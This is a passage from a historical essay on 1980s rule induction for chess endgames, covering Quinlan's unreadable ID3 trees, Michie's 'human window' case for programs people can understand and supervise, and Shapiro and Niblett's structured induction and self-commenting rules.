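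Michie added that the Edinburgh group had "repeatedly confirmed" the effect with other chess material, and cited a 1982 paper by Shapiro and Niblett. He said colleagues in industry had also seen it in programs for finding faults in circuit boards and for controlling industrial processes. He gave no numbers for these claims.

Later retellings exaggerated the story slightly. Gaines, in *Structured and Unstructured Induction with EDAGs*, quotes a 1991 version by Quinlan in which the tree was incomprehensible to "human chess experts", though the original story involved only one master. Quinlan was citing a 1986 essay by Michie, so the plural may have started there. Quinlan also says that ID3 derived the tree from a complete set of positions, whereas Michie speaks of a training set of 715 examples. Both can be true if 715 was the number of different sets of answers that the positions produced.

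Michie had a commercial interest in induction software, but it is hard to say which way it influenced his account. He was a director of Intelligent Terminals Ltd, which sold Expert-Ease, a package that used an extended form of ID3. He therefore had reason to keep quiet about the software's unreadable results, which makes his story more believable. But he went straight on to recommend dividing large problems into smaller ones, and to describe RuleMaster, a system that allowed this and was sold by the same company.

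The soybean rules also show that the verdict doesn't apply to everything a program learns from examples. Jacobsen understood the machine's rules well enough to adopt them. Shapiro thought them reasonably clear, though not ideal, and attributed their clarity to the modest complexity of the problem. Gaines notes that few people have repeated Jacobsen's experience.

The "total blackout" is an anecdote about one unnamed person, so it is weak evidence on its own. The claim that such trees are hard to read doesn't depend on it, because the reasons are visible in the trees themselves.

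### What makes a correct tree hard to read

Anyone who understands the questions in a decision tree can answer them one by one and reach the verdict. It is harder to understand the tree as a whole well enough to state its rule, spot a mistake in it or remember it at the board.

Quinlan's early experiments covered seven KRKN problems of increasing difficulty, and Gaines drew the tree for the third, which has seven attributes. Three are yes-or-no questions: whether the black king, the knight and the rook are in line, whether the rook bears on the king, and whether it bears on the knight. The other four are the distances from each king to the knight and to the rook, each with three possible values. Of the 648 possible combinations of these attributes, 647 appear in Quinlan's data, and Black is lost in 34 of them.

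Put in chess terms, the rule is short. White's rook attacks along a line that contains both the black king and the knight, so the king must respond and the knight is likely to fall. Black has two ways out:

- The king can take the rook, if the rook is next to it and the white king isn't guarding it.
- The king can keep the knight guarded, if it is no more than two squares away and the white king isn't next to the knight.

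If neither is possible, Black is lost. The tree that ID3 built for this has 11 tests and 20 verdicts.

Part of the difference comes from how ID3 picks its questions. The entropy of the 647 cases is 0.297, and each of the three yes-or-no questions has a gain of 0.055, compared with 0.014 or less for any of the distances. ID3 therefore puts these three first, as separate questions, although a chess player would see a single attack. Their gains tie exactly, so their order is arbitrary, but a reader would naturally look for a reason why one question stands above another, as they might with shelter and soaking in the umbrella tree.

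The order of the questions also changes from branch to branch, because ID3 recalculates the gains for each group of cases. After the question about the distance between the black king and the knight, some branches test the white king's distance from the knight and another tests the black king's distance from the rook. Each order suits the cases in its branch, but a reader who has understood one branch has to start again in the next.

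The tree is larger mainly because it can't represent "or" without repeating tests. Black is safe if the king can either guard the knight or take the rook. If the king can't guard the knight, the tree must check whether it can take the rook. The guard can fail in three ways. The king can be more than two squares from the knight, or it can be one square away or two squares away with the white king next to the knight. Each way is a different branch, so the tree tests the distance between the black king and the rook three times. No single place in the tree corresponds to "the king can take the rook", which is the idea a player would look for.

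Taking the rook can also fail in three ways, so the questions about a third way out would have to appear in as many as nine places, and those about a fourth in as many as 27. Quinlan's tree for "lost in 3 ply" has 84 tests but only 49 attributes to choose from, so at least 35 of the tests must repeat a question that appears elsewhere.

A large tree also puts too many conditions on each path. With 93 verdicts and mostly two-way questions, even a balanced tree would need six or seven questions to reach some of them, and ID3 seldom builds balanced trees. To understand a verdict near the bottom, a reader has to remember all the answers above it and has no name for the combination. A strong player recognises a few familiar patterns in a position, each of which combines several of these facts.

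The tree's omissions can also confuse experts. ID3 ignores an attribute that adds nothing to the verdict once the others are known. Michie observed that experts often consider such an attribute important and may object when it is missing. They may be wrong about the logic, but Michie suspected that these redundant features help experts think.

Gaines concluded that the fault was in the form of the decision tree, not in learning from examples. If safety is the default and only the exceptions are listed, the third KRKN problem shrinks to a small diagram that Gaines could restate in one sentence. The diagram contains the same information as the tree and seems easier to understand, but Gaines judged this by eye and didn't ask chess players to try it.

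A different notation helps only if the attributes suit the problem. Bloomfield gave an example from outside chess, in which points on a graph belong to one class if they lie on the diagonal line where *x* equals *y* and to another if they don't. If the only attributes are the values of *x* and *y*, a tree has to approximate the diagonal with one numerical limit after another, and the result looks arbitrary to anyone who has noticed the line. With the attribute "does *x* equal *y*?", the tree needs only one question. Bratko and Michie replied that any rule, whoever writes it, is limited by the terms available for stating it. For Quinlan's tree, the equivalent would have been attributes such as "the king can take the rook". ID3 could not invent them because it only selects from the attributes that people give it.

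## Michie's case for programs people can follow, 1980 to 1986

Quinlan's tree was correct and fast, but nobody could read it. Donald Michie thought this was a defect, and in some uses a dangerous one. According to IEEE Computer Society's *Donald Michie*, he broke codes at Bletchley Park during the war and took a doctorate in mammalian genetics before turning to computing. He directed the Machine Intelligence Research Unit at Edinburgh from 1974 to 1984.

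Michie had been thinking about the problem since the Toronto games, in which two International Masters failed to win with queen against rook. Niblett dates these games to 1978, but they must have been played by October 1977, when Michie described them in a report. *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, by van Emden and Vellino, quotes the report at length. After many failed attempts, Hans Berliner and the Canadian champion Lawrence Day wanted to know the ideas behind the defence. Thompson couldn't tell them, because the table contained only positions and their values, about 4 million entries in Michie's count. (This is roughly twice the 1.9 million given earlier, probably because he counted both sides' turns.) A human teacher could have said that White must now drive the enemy king to the edge. Michie called what was missing a "conceptual interface", a phrase he also used in the title of *Problems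 of the Conceptual Interface Between Machine and Human Problem-Solvers* (1980).

### Between calculation and lookup

A program can play queen against rook (KQKR) by storing only the rules of chess and searching every line of play, up to 61 plies deep, before each move. At the other extreme, it can store the answer for every position and look it up. Programs between these extremes store some knowledge and calculate the rest. Michie argued that there is a spectrum of programs for the same task, all equally complete and correct, that differ only in how they balance memory against calculation. For a computer, the best balance depends on what memory and calculation cost.

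A person has a much narrower choice of programs. Van Emden and Vellino explain Michie's idea as requiring that a person be able to both understand the program and carry it out.

A search program meets the first condition. It consists of the rules of chess and the principle that whatever is good for one side is bad for the other, so a reader can check it quickly. But nobody can carry it out, because people calculate slowly and can't hold many positions in mind at once. Even if a player considered only two moves at each turn, looking ten plies ahead would mean following 1,024 lines.

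Someone could print an endgame table like a telephone directory, with 400 entries on each of about 10,000 pages, and anyone could then look up the best move. But they would learn nothing about why it was best, and a master might even think it was a mistake.

Michie called the range of programs that meet both conditions the "human window", a term that appears in the subtitle of *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning. II* (1982). In *High-Road and Low-Road Programs* (1982), he described a kind of problem that leaves even a computer no other choice, because every program that is short enough is too slow and every program that is fast enough is too large. According to Michie, programmers mostly left such problems alone for the first twenty years of computing, partly because a human expert could usually find an acceptable approximation, for example in transport scheduling.

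One way to build a program in the middle of the spectrum is to have a chess expert divide the ending into stages, so that the program only needs to search as far as the goal of the current stage, such as confining the enemy king. If each side had ten moves to choose from, a search of thirty plies would cover 10³⁰ lines, but three searches of ten plies would cover only 3 × 10¹⁰. A person can also say what each stage is for. Michie designed a programming language, Advice Language, for programs of this kind. But if there were too many stages, a person could not remember them all, even if each one made sense.

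Quinlan's tree for the rook-and-knight ending (KRKN) also lies between the extremes, but it was unreadable.

| Program | What it stores | Work for one position | Can a person carry it out? | Can a person see the reason? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full search, KQKR | the rules of chess | all lines, up to 61 plies | no | yes, in principle |
| Endgame table, KQKR | about 4 million entries | one lookup | yes, from a printed copy | no |
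| Stages with short searches, KQKR | a few goals, and rules for choosing between them | one shallow search | perhaps, if the searches are short enough | yes |
| Quinlan's tree, KRKN | 84 tests using 49 attributes | one path through the tree | yes, on paper | no, judging by one master's reaction |

The tree therefore has the same weakness as the table, although it is thousands of times smaller. Van Emden and Vellino don't fully address this problem. They place programs that match classes of positions with moves inside the human window, and say, citing a paper by Quinlan, that machine learning can find the features that define those classes. But such programs are inside the window only if people can understand the features and how the program combines them, and ID3 does nothing to ensure this.

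Van Emden and Vellino also argue that the middle of the spectrum is cheapest. A search program runs much faster if it can store some earlier results, a technique Michie introduced in 1968, but each further increase in memory helps less. Similarly, compressing a table saves a lot of space at first and then less and less. The cheapest computer that can do the task will therefore probably run something in between, and "cognitively significant concepts" will save money. But they concede that even the cheapest computers can hold the full KQKR table, so for small endgames programmers would need a reason other than cost to write programs that people could follow.

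### What counts as a concept

Michie used the term "concept expression" only for a description that is correct, that a machine can compute, and that a person can learn and use. Earlier descriptions of chess endings had each failed one of these requirements. Players could read and use Fine's analysis of the rook-and-knight ending, but it contained mistakes. The textbook account of king and pawn against king was sound but not precise enough for a machine to follow. Quinlan's tree was correct and a machine could run it, but the master who saw it could not understand it. The soybean rules came close to meeting all three requirements.

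Judging whether a person can use a description is harder than judging whether it is correct. In his 1984 talk, Michie gave two questions for an expert to ask about a new rule on the screen: do I understand it, and can I check it in my head? If the answer to either was no, the expert would edit the rule or supply more examples and let the program try again. Shapiro calls these two qualities "cognitive compatibility".

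These questions rely on the expert's own opinion, and people can believe they understand a rule and still misapply it. A stricter test would be to teach someone the rule, then ask them to classify new positions without looking at it. Michie doesn't report such a test in his talk for either readable or unreadable rules.

### The steel mill at Hoogovens

Michie argued for the human window mainly on grounds of safety, and his main example came from a steel works. Hedley Voysey reported the case in *New Scientist* in 1977, and van Emden and Vellino "roughly" retell it.

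In the 1970s the Dutch company Hoogovens wanted to automate a mill that rolled hot slabs of steel into thin sheet. Each set of rollers makes the steel thinner and longer, so the next set has to turn faster. If the speeds are wrong, the whole line can stop, which is extremely expensive. Human operators had controlled the speeds, but not as well as the company wanted. The task seemed ideal for a computer because accurate mathematical models of the process existed.

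The computer did not perform satisfactorily either, so the company kept the operators on as supervisors, who could override it if they thought something was about to go wrong. But the operators couldn't make sense of how the line behaved under computer control. At first they were tempted to intervene when the computer was working correctly, and more accurately than they could have. Once they had learned to leave it alone, they also left it alone when it was failing.

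Both mistakes happen when an operator can't tell a machine's surprising but correct actions from its wrong ones. The operator must then either interfere too much or not interfere at all. A master with the power to override the chess table would have had the same problem, and would probably have stopped it from moving the rook far from its king, even when that was the best defence.

This is a good argument, but the Hoogovens case is weak evidence for it. The retelling gives no figures for how often the operators intervened or how many stoppages followed, and it omits what information they could see and how much training they received. Better displays or more practice might have solved the problem without any change to the control program. The program also wasn't produced by induction. It used mathematical models that engineers presumably understood, so it may have been clear to its designers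 but opaque to its operators.

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) raised concerns about the same kind of arrangement in process plants, where a human operator is expected to take over in abnormal conditions. Designers may regard operators as unreliable and inefficient and try to remove them from the system, but still leave them some of the work. Bainbridge was writing about industrial control in general and did not share Michie's interest in chess or in learning from examples, so their agreement carries some weight.

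Michie applied the argument to air traffic control, medical diagnosis and nuclear power stations, where a mistake could be far worse than a stopped production line. In the 1984 talk, he accepted black boxes in some applications, but not in the control software of a nuclear power station or in NORAD, the American system for warning of nuclear attack. His group had recently studied opaque software for two years for the European Economic Community and had found handwritten programs worrying enough already, and induction could now produce more opaque code very cheaply.

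In *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, a 1988 report for the US Army, Michie and Hayes-Michie restated the requirement as a "principle of symmetry", under which both computers and human brains should be able to interpret the rules. Without this, they wrote, automating critical functions such as air traffic control and nuclear accident warning "is seen as dangerous". They didn't say by whom, but they clearly held this view themselves.

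### Do people need to understand a program that is right?

If a table has been proved correct, it is not obvious why anyone should need an explanation. No one needs to supervise Thompson's table, and a player who overrode it could only make its play worse. Michie's concession about black boxes covers this case.

In most other uses, though, a proof covers only what its builders put into it. The builders of the KPa7KR table, for example, overlooked a stalemate. A steel mill or a power station has many more conditions to overlook, and a sensor can also fail. But a comparison with a separately made rule exposed the stalemate mistake, and a computer can compare two programs even if nobody understands either. The case is therefore better evidence for checking a program by independent means than for making it readable. A person still had to look at the position and decide which answer was wrong,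 but that is easy in chess.

Another difficulty is that people constantly rely on things they don't understand, including each other. Michie himself claimed that the harder a skill is, the less of it an expert can put into words. If so, the human controller in a power station can't fully explain their decisions either, and it seems unfair to require that of a program. I don't think this objection succeeds completely, but it does mean that readability is one source of trust among several. We trust pilots mainly because of their training and record, and because we have a fair idea of how people fail. A program can build up a record too, but its failures may be unlike any a supervisor has seen before.

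Van Emden and Vellino give an example in which reasons matter even when the program is strong. A grandmaster may consult a chess program during a game. If the grandmaster has overlooked a simple mistake, seeing the program's reply will be enough to reveal it. If they have a reasonably good move in mind and the program finds a better one, showing them the move alone probably won't persuade them. A program working inside the human window could explain the move. This seems right about how people behave, but a grandmaster who had seen the program win often enough would have good reason to play its move without an explanation.

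The boundaries of the window are also unclear. Michie's argument depends on limits to human memory and calculation, which vary with the person and the task. Jansen's figures for KQKR suggest that a stage is short enough if a master can finish it in about seven moves, but this may not hold for other endings or for club players.

Whether people can follow a program also depends on how it is written. Gaines's one-sentence version of a KRKN tree suggests that a program that seems to be outside the human window may only need a better notation. Practice can also help, as it seems to have helped Browne. Saying that a program is inside or outside the window is therefore an empirical claim about particular people. Michie treated it partly that way, since he thought researchers had to find out for each task whether a window existed at all. By 1988, he and Hayes-Michie called problems "ultra-complex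 domains" if human experts might be unable to form adequate concepts for them without help.

### Readable rules that may be false

Michie's critics also doubted whether learning from examples could produce knowledge. Bloomfield, in *Capturing Expertise by Rule Induction*, started from the philosophical problem of induction. Someone who has seen only white swans may conclude that all swans are white, but they can't prove it without seeing every swan. Any set of examples also fits an unlimited number of rules.

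Shapiro accepted this, except where the examples cover every possible case, as they can in a small chess endgame. The rule is then just a shorter way of writing down the facts. Bloomfield agreed that induction was useful in such areas, but pointed out that most expertise has no complete list of cases to check against.

As a second safeguard, people who worked with induction kept only rules that an expert found intelligible and plausible. Bloomfield thought this was weaker than it looked, and borrowed an example from J. Fox. If a program learns to diagnose patients from their records and every patient has a different age, then age alone separates the examples perfectly, even if it has nothing to do with the disease. A doctor would notice this, but might miss a false connection that sounded medically reasonable, because its plausibility would make it easier to believe.

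The rules could also be unstable. Bloomfield studied the ID3 package Expert-Ease, which could handle up to about 300 examples. Adding a single example sometimes produced a substantially different-looking tree that tested attributes the previous one had ignored. If both trees seem plausible, it is hard to call either one the expert's rule. Experts may not use rules at all. Bloomfield cites the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, who argued that experts rely on whole remembered experiences. Bloomfield also warns that experts may adopt the assumptions of the person questioning them. An expert who approves a rule may only mean that it sounds reasonable.

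This is a serious objection to claims that a program has captured an expert's knowledge, but a weaker one to the human window, which requires only that a person can follow and use the rule. Jacobsen preferred the machine's soybean rules to his own. Michie thought such "new and improved codifications" were valuable even if no one ran them on a computer.

Bloomfield also compared induced rules with mathematics. For convex solids, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is always 2. A cube, for example, has 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. If ID3 were given these three numbers for many solids, real and impossible, and had to tell them apart, it would divide the numbers into ranges and never arrive at the formula. An impossible solid with 8 corners, 13 edges and 6 faces is so close to the cube that the tree could easily accept it. Even if ID3 did find the formula, Bloomfield says,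 it would have no proof, whereas mathematicians have several. If someone has checked a tree against every position in an endgame, the check is a proof, but it still doesn't explain why the rule holds.

The difference matters a great deal outside chess. Bloomfield noted that some supporters of induction wanted to use it for landing aircraft and controlling nuclear power plants, and argued that the decision to use it should depend partly on the consequences of a wrong classification. WILLARD, a program that Michie presented in the 1984 talk, forecast severe thunderstorms in the central United States and could explain its reasoning on demand. Its rules were divided among thirty small modules, as Michie recommended for large problems. Its builders used about 140 examples out of a possible nine million situations, or one in every 64,000. Michie said that it compared favourably with the national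 storm forecasting centre over a number of test cases, but no table existed for checking the rest of the possible situations.

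## Structured induction: dividing an endgame into named subproblems, 1980 to 1983

Structured induction divides a large problem into small modules, a method also used to build WILLARD. Alen Shapiro and Timothy Niblett, two of Michie's students, developed it on chess endgames. They kept Quinlan's ID3 but wanted decision trees that people could read.

In structured induction, an expert first groups related questions, and ID3 then builds a small tree for each group instead of one large tree from all the attributes. Shapiro wanted the rules to be completely correct and "brain-compatible", meaning that a person could understand them and apply them in their head.

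### Splitting the question and building it up again

The method borrows from structured programming, in which programmers split a large task into short procedures. It has six steps:

1. The expert lists the few questions that matter most in deciding the problem.
2. The expert and a programmer go through the list. If the programmer can write a short routine that answers a question directly, the question becomes a basic attribute. If not, it becomes a subproblem, and the expert splits it into smaller questions in the same way.
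3. When nothing is left to split, the programmer writes the routines.
4. Starting with the lowest subproblems, the expert supplies example positions with the right answers, and ID3 builds a small tree for each subproblem.
5. The expert tries each tree on more positions until satisfied with it, and gives it a name. The tree then serves as an attribute one level up, just like a basic one.
6. The tree at the top answers the original question.

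ID3's tree for Quinlan's third rook-and-knight problem had 11 tests, and the idea "the king can take the rook" was spread over three branches. With structured induction, an expert could have named three subproblems: whether the rook attacks the king and the knight along one line, whether the king can take the rook, and whether the king can guard the knight. These need three, two and two tests, and the tree above them needs three more. The total of ten is only one fewer, but no part has more than three tests, and each idea has a name and appears in one place.

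The resulting trees usually have a simple shape that Shapiro calls linear. One answer to each question gives the result, and the other leads to the next question. A reader can go down the list and stop at the first result, without having to remember a combination of earlier answers.

The basic attributes still need ordinary programming. Shapiro wrote most of them with a tool that treats the board as a set of grids, each with 64 ones and zeros. To test whether the black king can take the pawn at once, the routine marks each king on a separate grid and expands the mark to cover every square that king attacks. It then removes the white king's squares from the black king's squares and checks whether the pawn stands on one of those left. This took less than half a millisecond on a PDP-11/34. Chess Programming Wiki's *Alen Shapiro* traces the tool to Shapiro's work with Ivan Bratko and Zdenek Zdrahal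 in 1979 and 1980.

### Interactive ID3

Without a table, an expert has to supply the examples and their answers, and experts aren't good at listing in advance every example a program might need. Shapiro found that they did best when they could concentrate on one aspect of a problem and react to the program's mistakes. He wrote a version of ID3 for this purpose, Interactive ID3, in which the expert and the program take turns responding to each other as the decision tree changes.

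The expert types in a position. The program works out the value of every attribute, and the expert then gives the verdict. What happens next depends on how the example compares with the current tree and the earlier examples:

- If the tree gets the example wrong, the example joins the working set and the program can build a new tree.
- If the tree gets it right but the combination of attribute values is new, the program stores the example separately. It checks every later tree against this store, because a new tree may get wrong what an old one got right.
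- If an earlier example had the same attribute values but a different verdict, the program reports a clash.
- If an earlier example had the same values and the same verdict, the program ignores the new one.

If the tree misclassifies a position, building a new tree easily corrects the error. A clash is more serious because people have to find its cause, which may also be a programming mistake in one of the attributes.

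Shapiro got the best results by asking the expert for positions that the current tree would probably get wrong. Rob Gordon and Marcel Schoppers, graduate students at the University of Illinois whose report the thesis reprints, drew the process as an "engineering loop". In their version, the programmer could also reject a correct tree for being badly shaped and ask for different attributes or a further split. But the programmer could not move positions between the expert's subproblems, because the division would then no longer match how the expert saw the game.

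### King and pawn against king

Shapiro and Niblett tried the method first on KPK with Black to move. Niblett acted as the expert, and a table supplied the answers. The division followed a strategy that Niblett had already worked out from Averbakh and Maizelis's textbook, and it had five subproblems:

- **The pawn can run.** White can push the pawn safely to the last rank without moving the king.
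- **Main pattern.** The pawn is on ranks 2 to 4, and the white king can reach one of its critical squares.
- **Rook's pawn.** The pawn is on the edge of the board, where different rules apply.
- **Rank 5 or 6.** The pawn is further up, and the white king can reach a winning position near it.
- **Rank 7.** The pawn is one step from promotion but can't yet promote safely.

The tree for rank 7 is the smallest. ID3 needed only three examples to build it, and it has three tests:

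1. Is the pawn on the seventh rank and not on the edge of the board? If not, the answer is no.
2. Can the white king force its way next to the pawn? If not, the answer is no.
3. Is Black in stalemate? If so, the answer is no. Otherwise it is yes.

With the white king on a6, the pawn on b7 and the black king on c6, Black can't take the pawn because the white king guards it, so the black king goes to c7 to cover the promotion square. The white king then moves to a7, where it guards both the pawn and b8, and the pawn promotes on the next move. The third test is needed for only three positions.

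The top-level tree tests the five subproblems in turn, and a yes to any of them means that Black is lost. This would have been enough with White to move, but with Black to move the group found a few positions where all five answers were no and White still won. In these positions, one Black king move keeps White from the main pattern and others stop the pawn from running, but no move does both, so White always gets one or the other. A sixth attribute, "interfere", catches these cases.

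The KPK work took about six weeks of one person's time, half of it spent on the rook's pawn and the main pattern. The rook's pawn went through eight rounds before the clashes stopped, and its list of attributes grew from four to ten. Changing an attribute to remove one clash often caused another elsewhere.

The table made this worse in one respect, because it exposed every failure and the programmers often fixed one by adjusting an existing attribute. The trees stayed short, but Shapiro admitted that some attributes had become "cumbersome and internally opaque", and that the KPK rule was harder to understand than the next one. Leaving a few failures alone might have been better. Without two attributes for special cases, the tree for "the pawn can run" shrinks from 17 nodes to 13 and is still right for 99.998 per cent of positions, or all but about two of them.

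### King and pawn on a7 against king and rook

No table existed for KPa7KR while the rule was being made. The rule had to decide only whether White, to move, could force a win. Shapiro considered a7 the most difficult square for the pawn. None of the five endgame books Shapiro consulted covered this case, and the chess masters he asked thought nobody could ever write out a complete rule unaided.

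Gordon and Schoppers made the first division in late 1981 as a class project supervised by Shapiro. All three were fairly ordinary club players. They reasoned that White's pawn is one step from becoming a queen, so White wins unless something delays the promotion and Black can profit from the delay. The rook moves so freely that any profit for Black would come quickly, so the main task was to list the possible delays.

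They kept each tree to at most seven attributes and tried to keep each attribute to one screenful of code. When the routine for one attribute, "can Black attack the queening square soon?", grew to 55 lines, Shapiro turned it into a subproblem. Shapiro recorded the old routine's answers on every example collected so far, then boxed and named groups of related lines. ID3 built a tree to replace the routine, using the named groups as attributes and the recorded answers as examples. The new code was slightly longer, at 61 lines, but no attribute in it had more than 21.

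The finished rule had nine trees and 36 basic attributes. According to Gaines, who rebuilt the rule in another notation in the 1990s, 35 of the attributes have two possible answers and one has three. Gaines reports 122 nodes in the trees, but the trees in the thesis have 108.

| Question the tree answers | Part of | Tests | Positions that reach it | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the position won for White? | | 5 | 209,718 | 129,825 |
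| Is there a simple delay to queening? | won for White | 5 | 188,327 | 43,663 |
| Is there a delay because Black threatens mate? | simple delay | 5 | 188,327 | 821 |
| Is there a delay because the white king is on a8? | simple delay | 4 | 187,506 | 3,152 |
| Is there a delay because White is in check? | simple delay | 7 | 184,354 | 32,698 |
| Can Black attack the queening square soon? | check | 5 | 30,714 | 27,677 |
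| Is there a delay because of a double attack? | simple delay | 6 | 151,656 | 6,962 |
| Does the double attack work? | double attack | 6 | 6,584 | 6,094 |
| Is there a delayed skewer? | won for White | 6 | 108,535 | 101 |

The top tree first tests whether White can take the rook safely. If so, White wins, which settles 21,391 positions. Otherwise, White fails to win if there is a simple delay, if a black piece already controls a8, if White is stalemated, or if Black has a delayed skewer. White wins the remaining 108,434 positions because nothing stops the pawn.

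**Check** is the most common delay. If the white king is on e3 and the black rook checks from e1, for example, the king must leave the e-file. The rook then goes to e8 and takes the pawn if it promotes. The white king can sometimes prevent this by stepping towards the squares the rook needs, but it often has too many to cover. From b6, it can keep a rook on c5 from reaching a5 but not c8. Asking whether the king is overloaded settles 26,233 positions, more than any other question about delays.

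A mate threat can work even if White queens. With the white king on h1, the black king on g3 and the black rook on d5, Black can answer the pawn's promotion on a8 with mate on d1, because the new queen can neither take the rook nor block the check. The tree therefore tests whether the new queen would cover the mating square or give check, since either would remove the threat.

A white king on a8 blocks its own pawn and must move before the pawn can advance. Black uses that move to bring the rook to the a-file or the eighth rank. This alone settles 3,055 of the 3,152 positions in this group.

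In a **double attack**, the rook attacks the king and the new queen at the same time after the pawn has promoted. It is a fork if the rook lands between them, and a skewer if the king is in front and must move, exposing the queen behind it to capture. The tree applies only when the white king is on the edge of the board and not on a8. It checks that the black king isn't blocking its own rook and that the new queen won't give check. Then it tests which king controls the square where the rook would land. If only the black king does, the attack works, and if only the white king does, it fails. If both or neither do, the result depends on whether the rook has another way to make the threat work, such as repeating it from another square.

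The simple delays also include 30 positions with a hidden check, in which the black king moves out of its rook's way and uncovers an attack.

**A delayed skewer** takes one more move. With the white king on e7, the black king on e5 and the rook on h3, White queens and the rook checks on h7. The black king guards d6, e6 and f6, so the white king has to go to the eighth rank. The rook checks again on h8, and when the king moves away, it takes the queen on a8.

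This last idea decides only 101 positions, and Shapiro thought it probably belonged among the simple delays. It has its own place near the top because Danny Kopec, the chess master who tested the rule, preferred it there. Its position doesn't affect the verdict, because questions in a linear tree that lead to the same verdict can be asked in any order. An expert can therefore choose the order that seems most natural.

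### Kopec's attempts to break the rule

When the students could find no more mistakes, Shapiro took the rule back to Britain and gave it to Kopec, a former Scottish champion. To find positions that the rule got wrong, Kopec supplied 263 that he thought representative of the endgame, in batches of about ninety. They revealed 23 faults. After each batch, the group repaired the rule and saved a copy.

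The group did not have a table for the endgame until this work was over. Shapiro then ran the four saved versions on all 209,718 positions.

| Stage | Examples from | New examples | Total | Positions wrong | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Illinois group | 101 | 101 | 1,918 | 99.085% |
| 2 | Kopec | 80 | 181 | 227 | 99.892% |
| 3 | Kopec | 80 | 261 | 69 | 99.967% |
| 4 | Kopec | 103 | 364 | 15 | 99.993% |

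The total includes 39 duplicates, so 325 different examples were enough to get all but 15 positions right. For comparison, a rule that called every position a win would be right about 62 per cent of the time. The final trees depend on even fewer examples, at most 12 for each of the nine.

The Illinois stage took about four weeks of one person's work, and Kopec's three stages took six more. These later stages raised the score by less than one percentage point but removed more than 99 per cent of the remaining errors. Kopec's first 80 examples removed 1,691 of them, because each fault he found usually affected a whole family of positions.

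Kopec and the others also misjudged some examples, which Shapiro calls a major nuisance in the first three stages. These errors weren't hard to find, because each eventually contradicted a correct example, but Shapiro warned that they might be harder to find in other problems.

The figures for KPa7KR shouldn't be taken as typical of the method. Robert Reinke and Daniel Fraisl, also at Illinois, later made a rule for the same endgame with the pawn on b7. They reused most of the division for a7, which saved them a great deal of work, and finished in about two weeks. The Edinburgh group checked the rule against a table and found it 94.8 per cent correct, with more than 10,000 positions wrong. The two students had suspected that the division didn't fit, because delayed skewers are much more important with the pawn on b7 and the rule dealt with them in three separate places. They had about sixty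 examples from Kopec but no expert to help them test the finished trees, so it's hard to say how much of the difference came from the division and how much from the testing.

### A rule that prints its reasons

At Michie's suggestion, Shapiro added a feature called self-commenting. The expert writes a line of English for each question in the rule, and another for each answer if a plain yes or no isn't enough. When the rule runs on a position, it prints each question it reaches and then the answer, indented to show which tree the question belongs to. A programmer can leave the comments out to make the rule run faster.

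Shapiro's example has the white king on g8, the pawn on a7, the black king on c7 and the black rook on d4, with White to move. No black piece controls a8, so the pawn can queen, but the rook then goes to d8, checking the king and attacking the queen. If the king moves, the rook takes the queen. If the queen takes the rook, the black king recaptures from c7 and the game is a draw. If White makes another move before queening, Black has time to attack the pawn and win it.

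The rule reaches the same conclusion in twelve basic questions. The table gives them in the order in which the rule printed them.

| Tree | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Won for White | Can White take the rook safely? | no |
| Won for White | Does a black piece control a8? | no |
| Won for White | Is White in stalemate? | no |
| Delayed skewer | Are the kings in a special pattern that allows one? | no |
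| Delayed skewer | Is the white king one step from the relevant edge? | no |
| Mate threat | Can the rook safely reach a mating square? | no, there is none |
| King on a8 | Is the white king on a8? | no |
| Check | Is White in check? | no |
| Double attack | Is the white king on an edge, but not on a8? | yes |
| Double attack | Is the black king in the rook's way? | no |
| Double attack | Would the new queen attack the black king? | no |
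| Double attack | Does either king control the square where the rook would land? | yes, the black king |

The square in the last question is d8. Since only the black king controls it, the double attack works. That gives the tree above a simple delay to queening, and the top tree returns "not won". (The version that produced this printout tested for simple delays last, not second as in the finished tree, which doesn't affect the verdict.)

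The comments were useful for finding mistakes because a player can check each of these answers by looking at the board. If a fault in the routine for the last question had made the rule wrongly call this position a win, the printout would have shown the white king as controlling d8, and anyone can see that a king on g8 doesn't. Without the comments, a programmer would know only that the verdict was wrong and would have to search the trees and routines for the cause.

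Shapiro used the comments in this way to correct the 15 positions that the rule still got wrong after Kopec's last batch. The work took less than two hours, and the rule then gave the correct result in all 209,718 positions. Shapiro says that errors of similar subtlety had earlier taken about twenty times as long to correct. The table must have accounted for some of the improvement, because it identified all the remaining errors at once, but it showed only which verdicts were wrong. Shapiro could use the comments to find the question that caused each error. Each question belonged to a small tree, so correcting it was unlikely to upset the rest of the rule.

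The full printout was a poor explanation for a player, though, because it began with irrelevant details and gave the answers to the main questions only at the end. Shapiro therefore wrote two other versions by hand. One starts from the basic facts and works up to the verdict. The other, suggested by Bratko, does the same but leaves out every test that made no difference. For the position above, this shorter version needs only four facts: the black king controls the landing square, the new queen doesn't attack the black king, the black king isn't in the way, and the white king is on an edge. These imply that there is a double attack, that it delays queening, and that White doesn't win. Kopec saw all three versions of this one example and clearly preferred the shortest. He thought it would probably be all an expert user needed, but someone repairing the rule would still need the full version.

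A rule could also classify a position correctly for an odd reason. The expert had supplied an attribute for checkmate, but ID3 left it out because the other attributes already classified the mated positions correctly. With the white king on a8, the black king on c7 and the rook on h8, White is checkmated, but the rule attributes the failure to win to a delay caused by the white king's position on a8. This didn't trouble the experts at first, since they hardly thought about checkmate in this endgame. Shapiro considered it a fault once the rule had to serve as an explanation, and proposed letting experts impose conditions on a tree, such as requiring it to include the question about checkmate. Interactive ID3 could not accept such conditions, but Niblett was working on a system that would.

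## What the expert's division contributed, and how far readability was tested

ID3 built the finished rule for KPa7KR from 36 basic attributes, using the experts' division of the problem into nine trees. To find out how much the division contributed, Shapiro had ID3 build a single tree from all 36 attributes at once, given the correct verdict for each of the 3,196 combinations of attribute values that occur in the endgame.

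By varying ID3's settings, Shapiro obtained 50 single trees, all completely correct. The table compares the smallest of them with the structured rule.

| | Structured rule | Smallest single tree |
|---|---|---|
| Examples needed | 61 | 175 |
| Questions | 49 in nine trees, 8 of which call another tree | 40 in one tree |
| Most questions in one tree | 7 | 40 |
| ID3's building time | 3 seconds | 16 minutes |

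The building times aren't quite comparable, because ID3 had to search all 3,196 cases to build the single tree, while for the structured rule it worked from examples that people had already chosen. More surprisingly, the structured rule has 41 basic questions, not counting its eight calls, so it is no shorter than the single tree.

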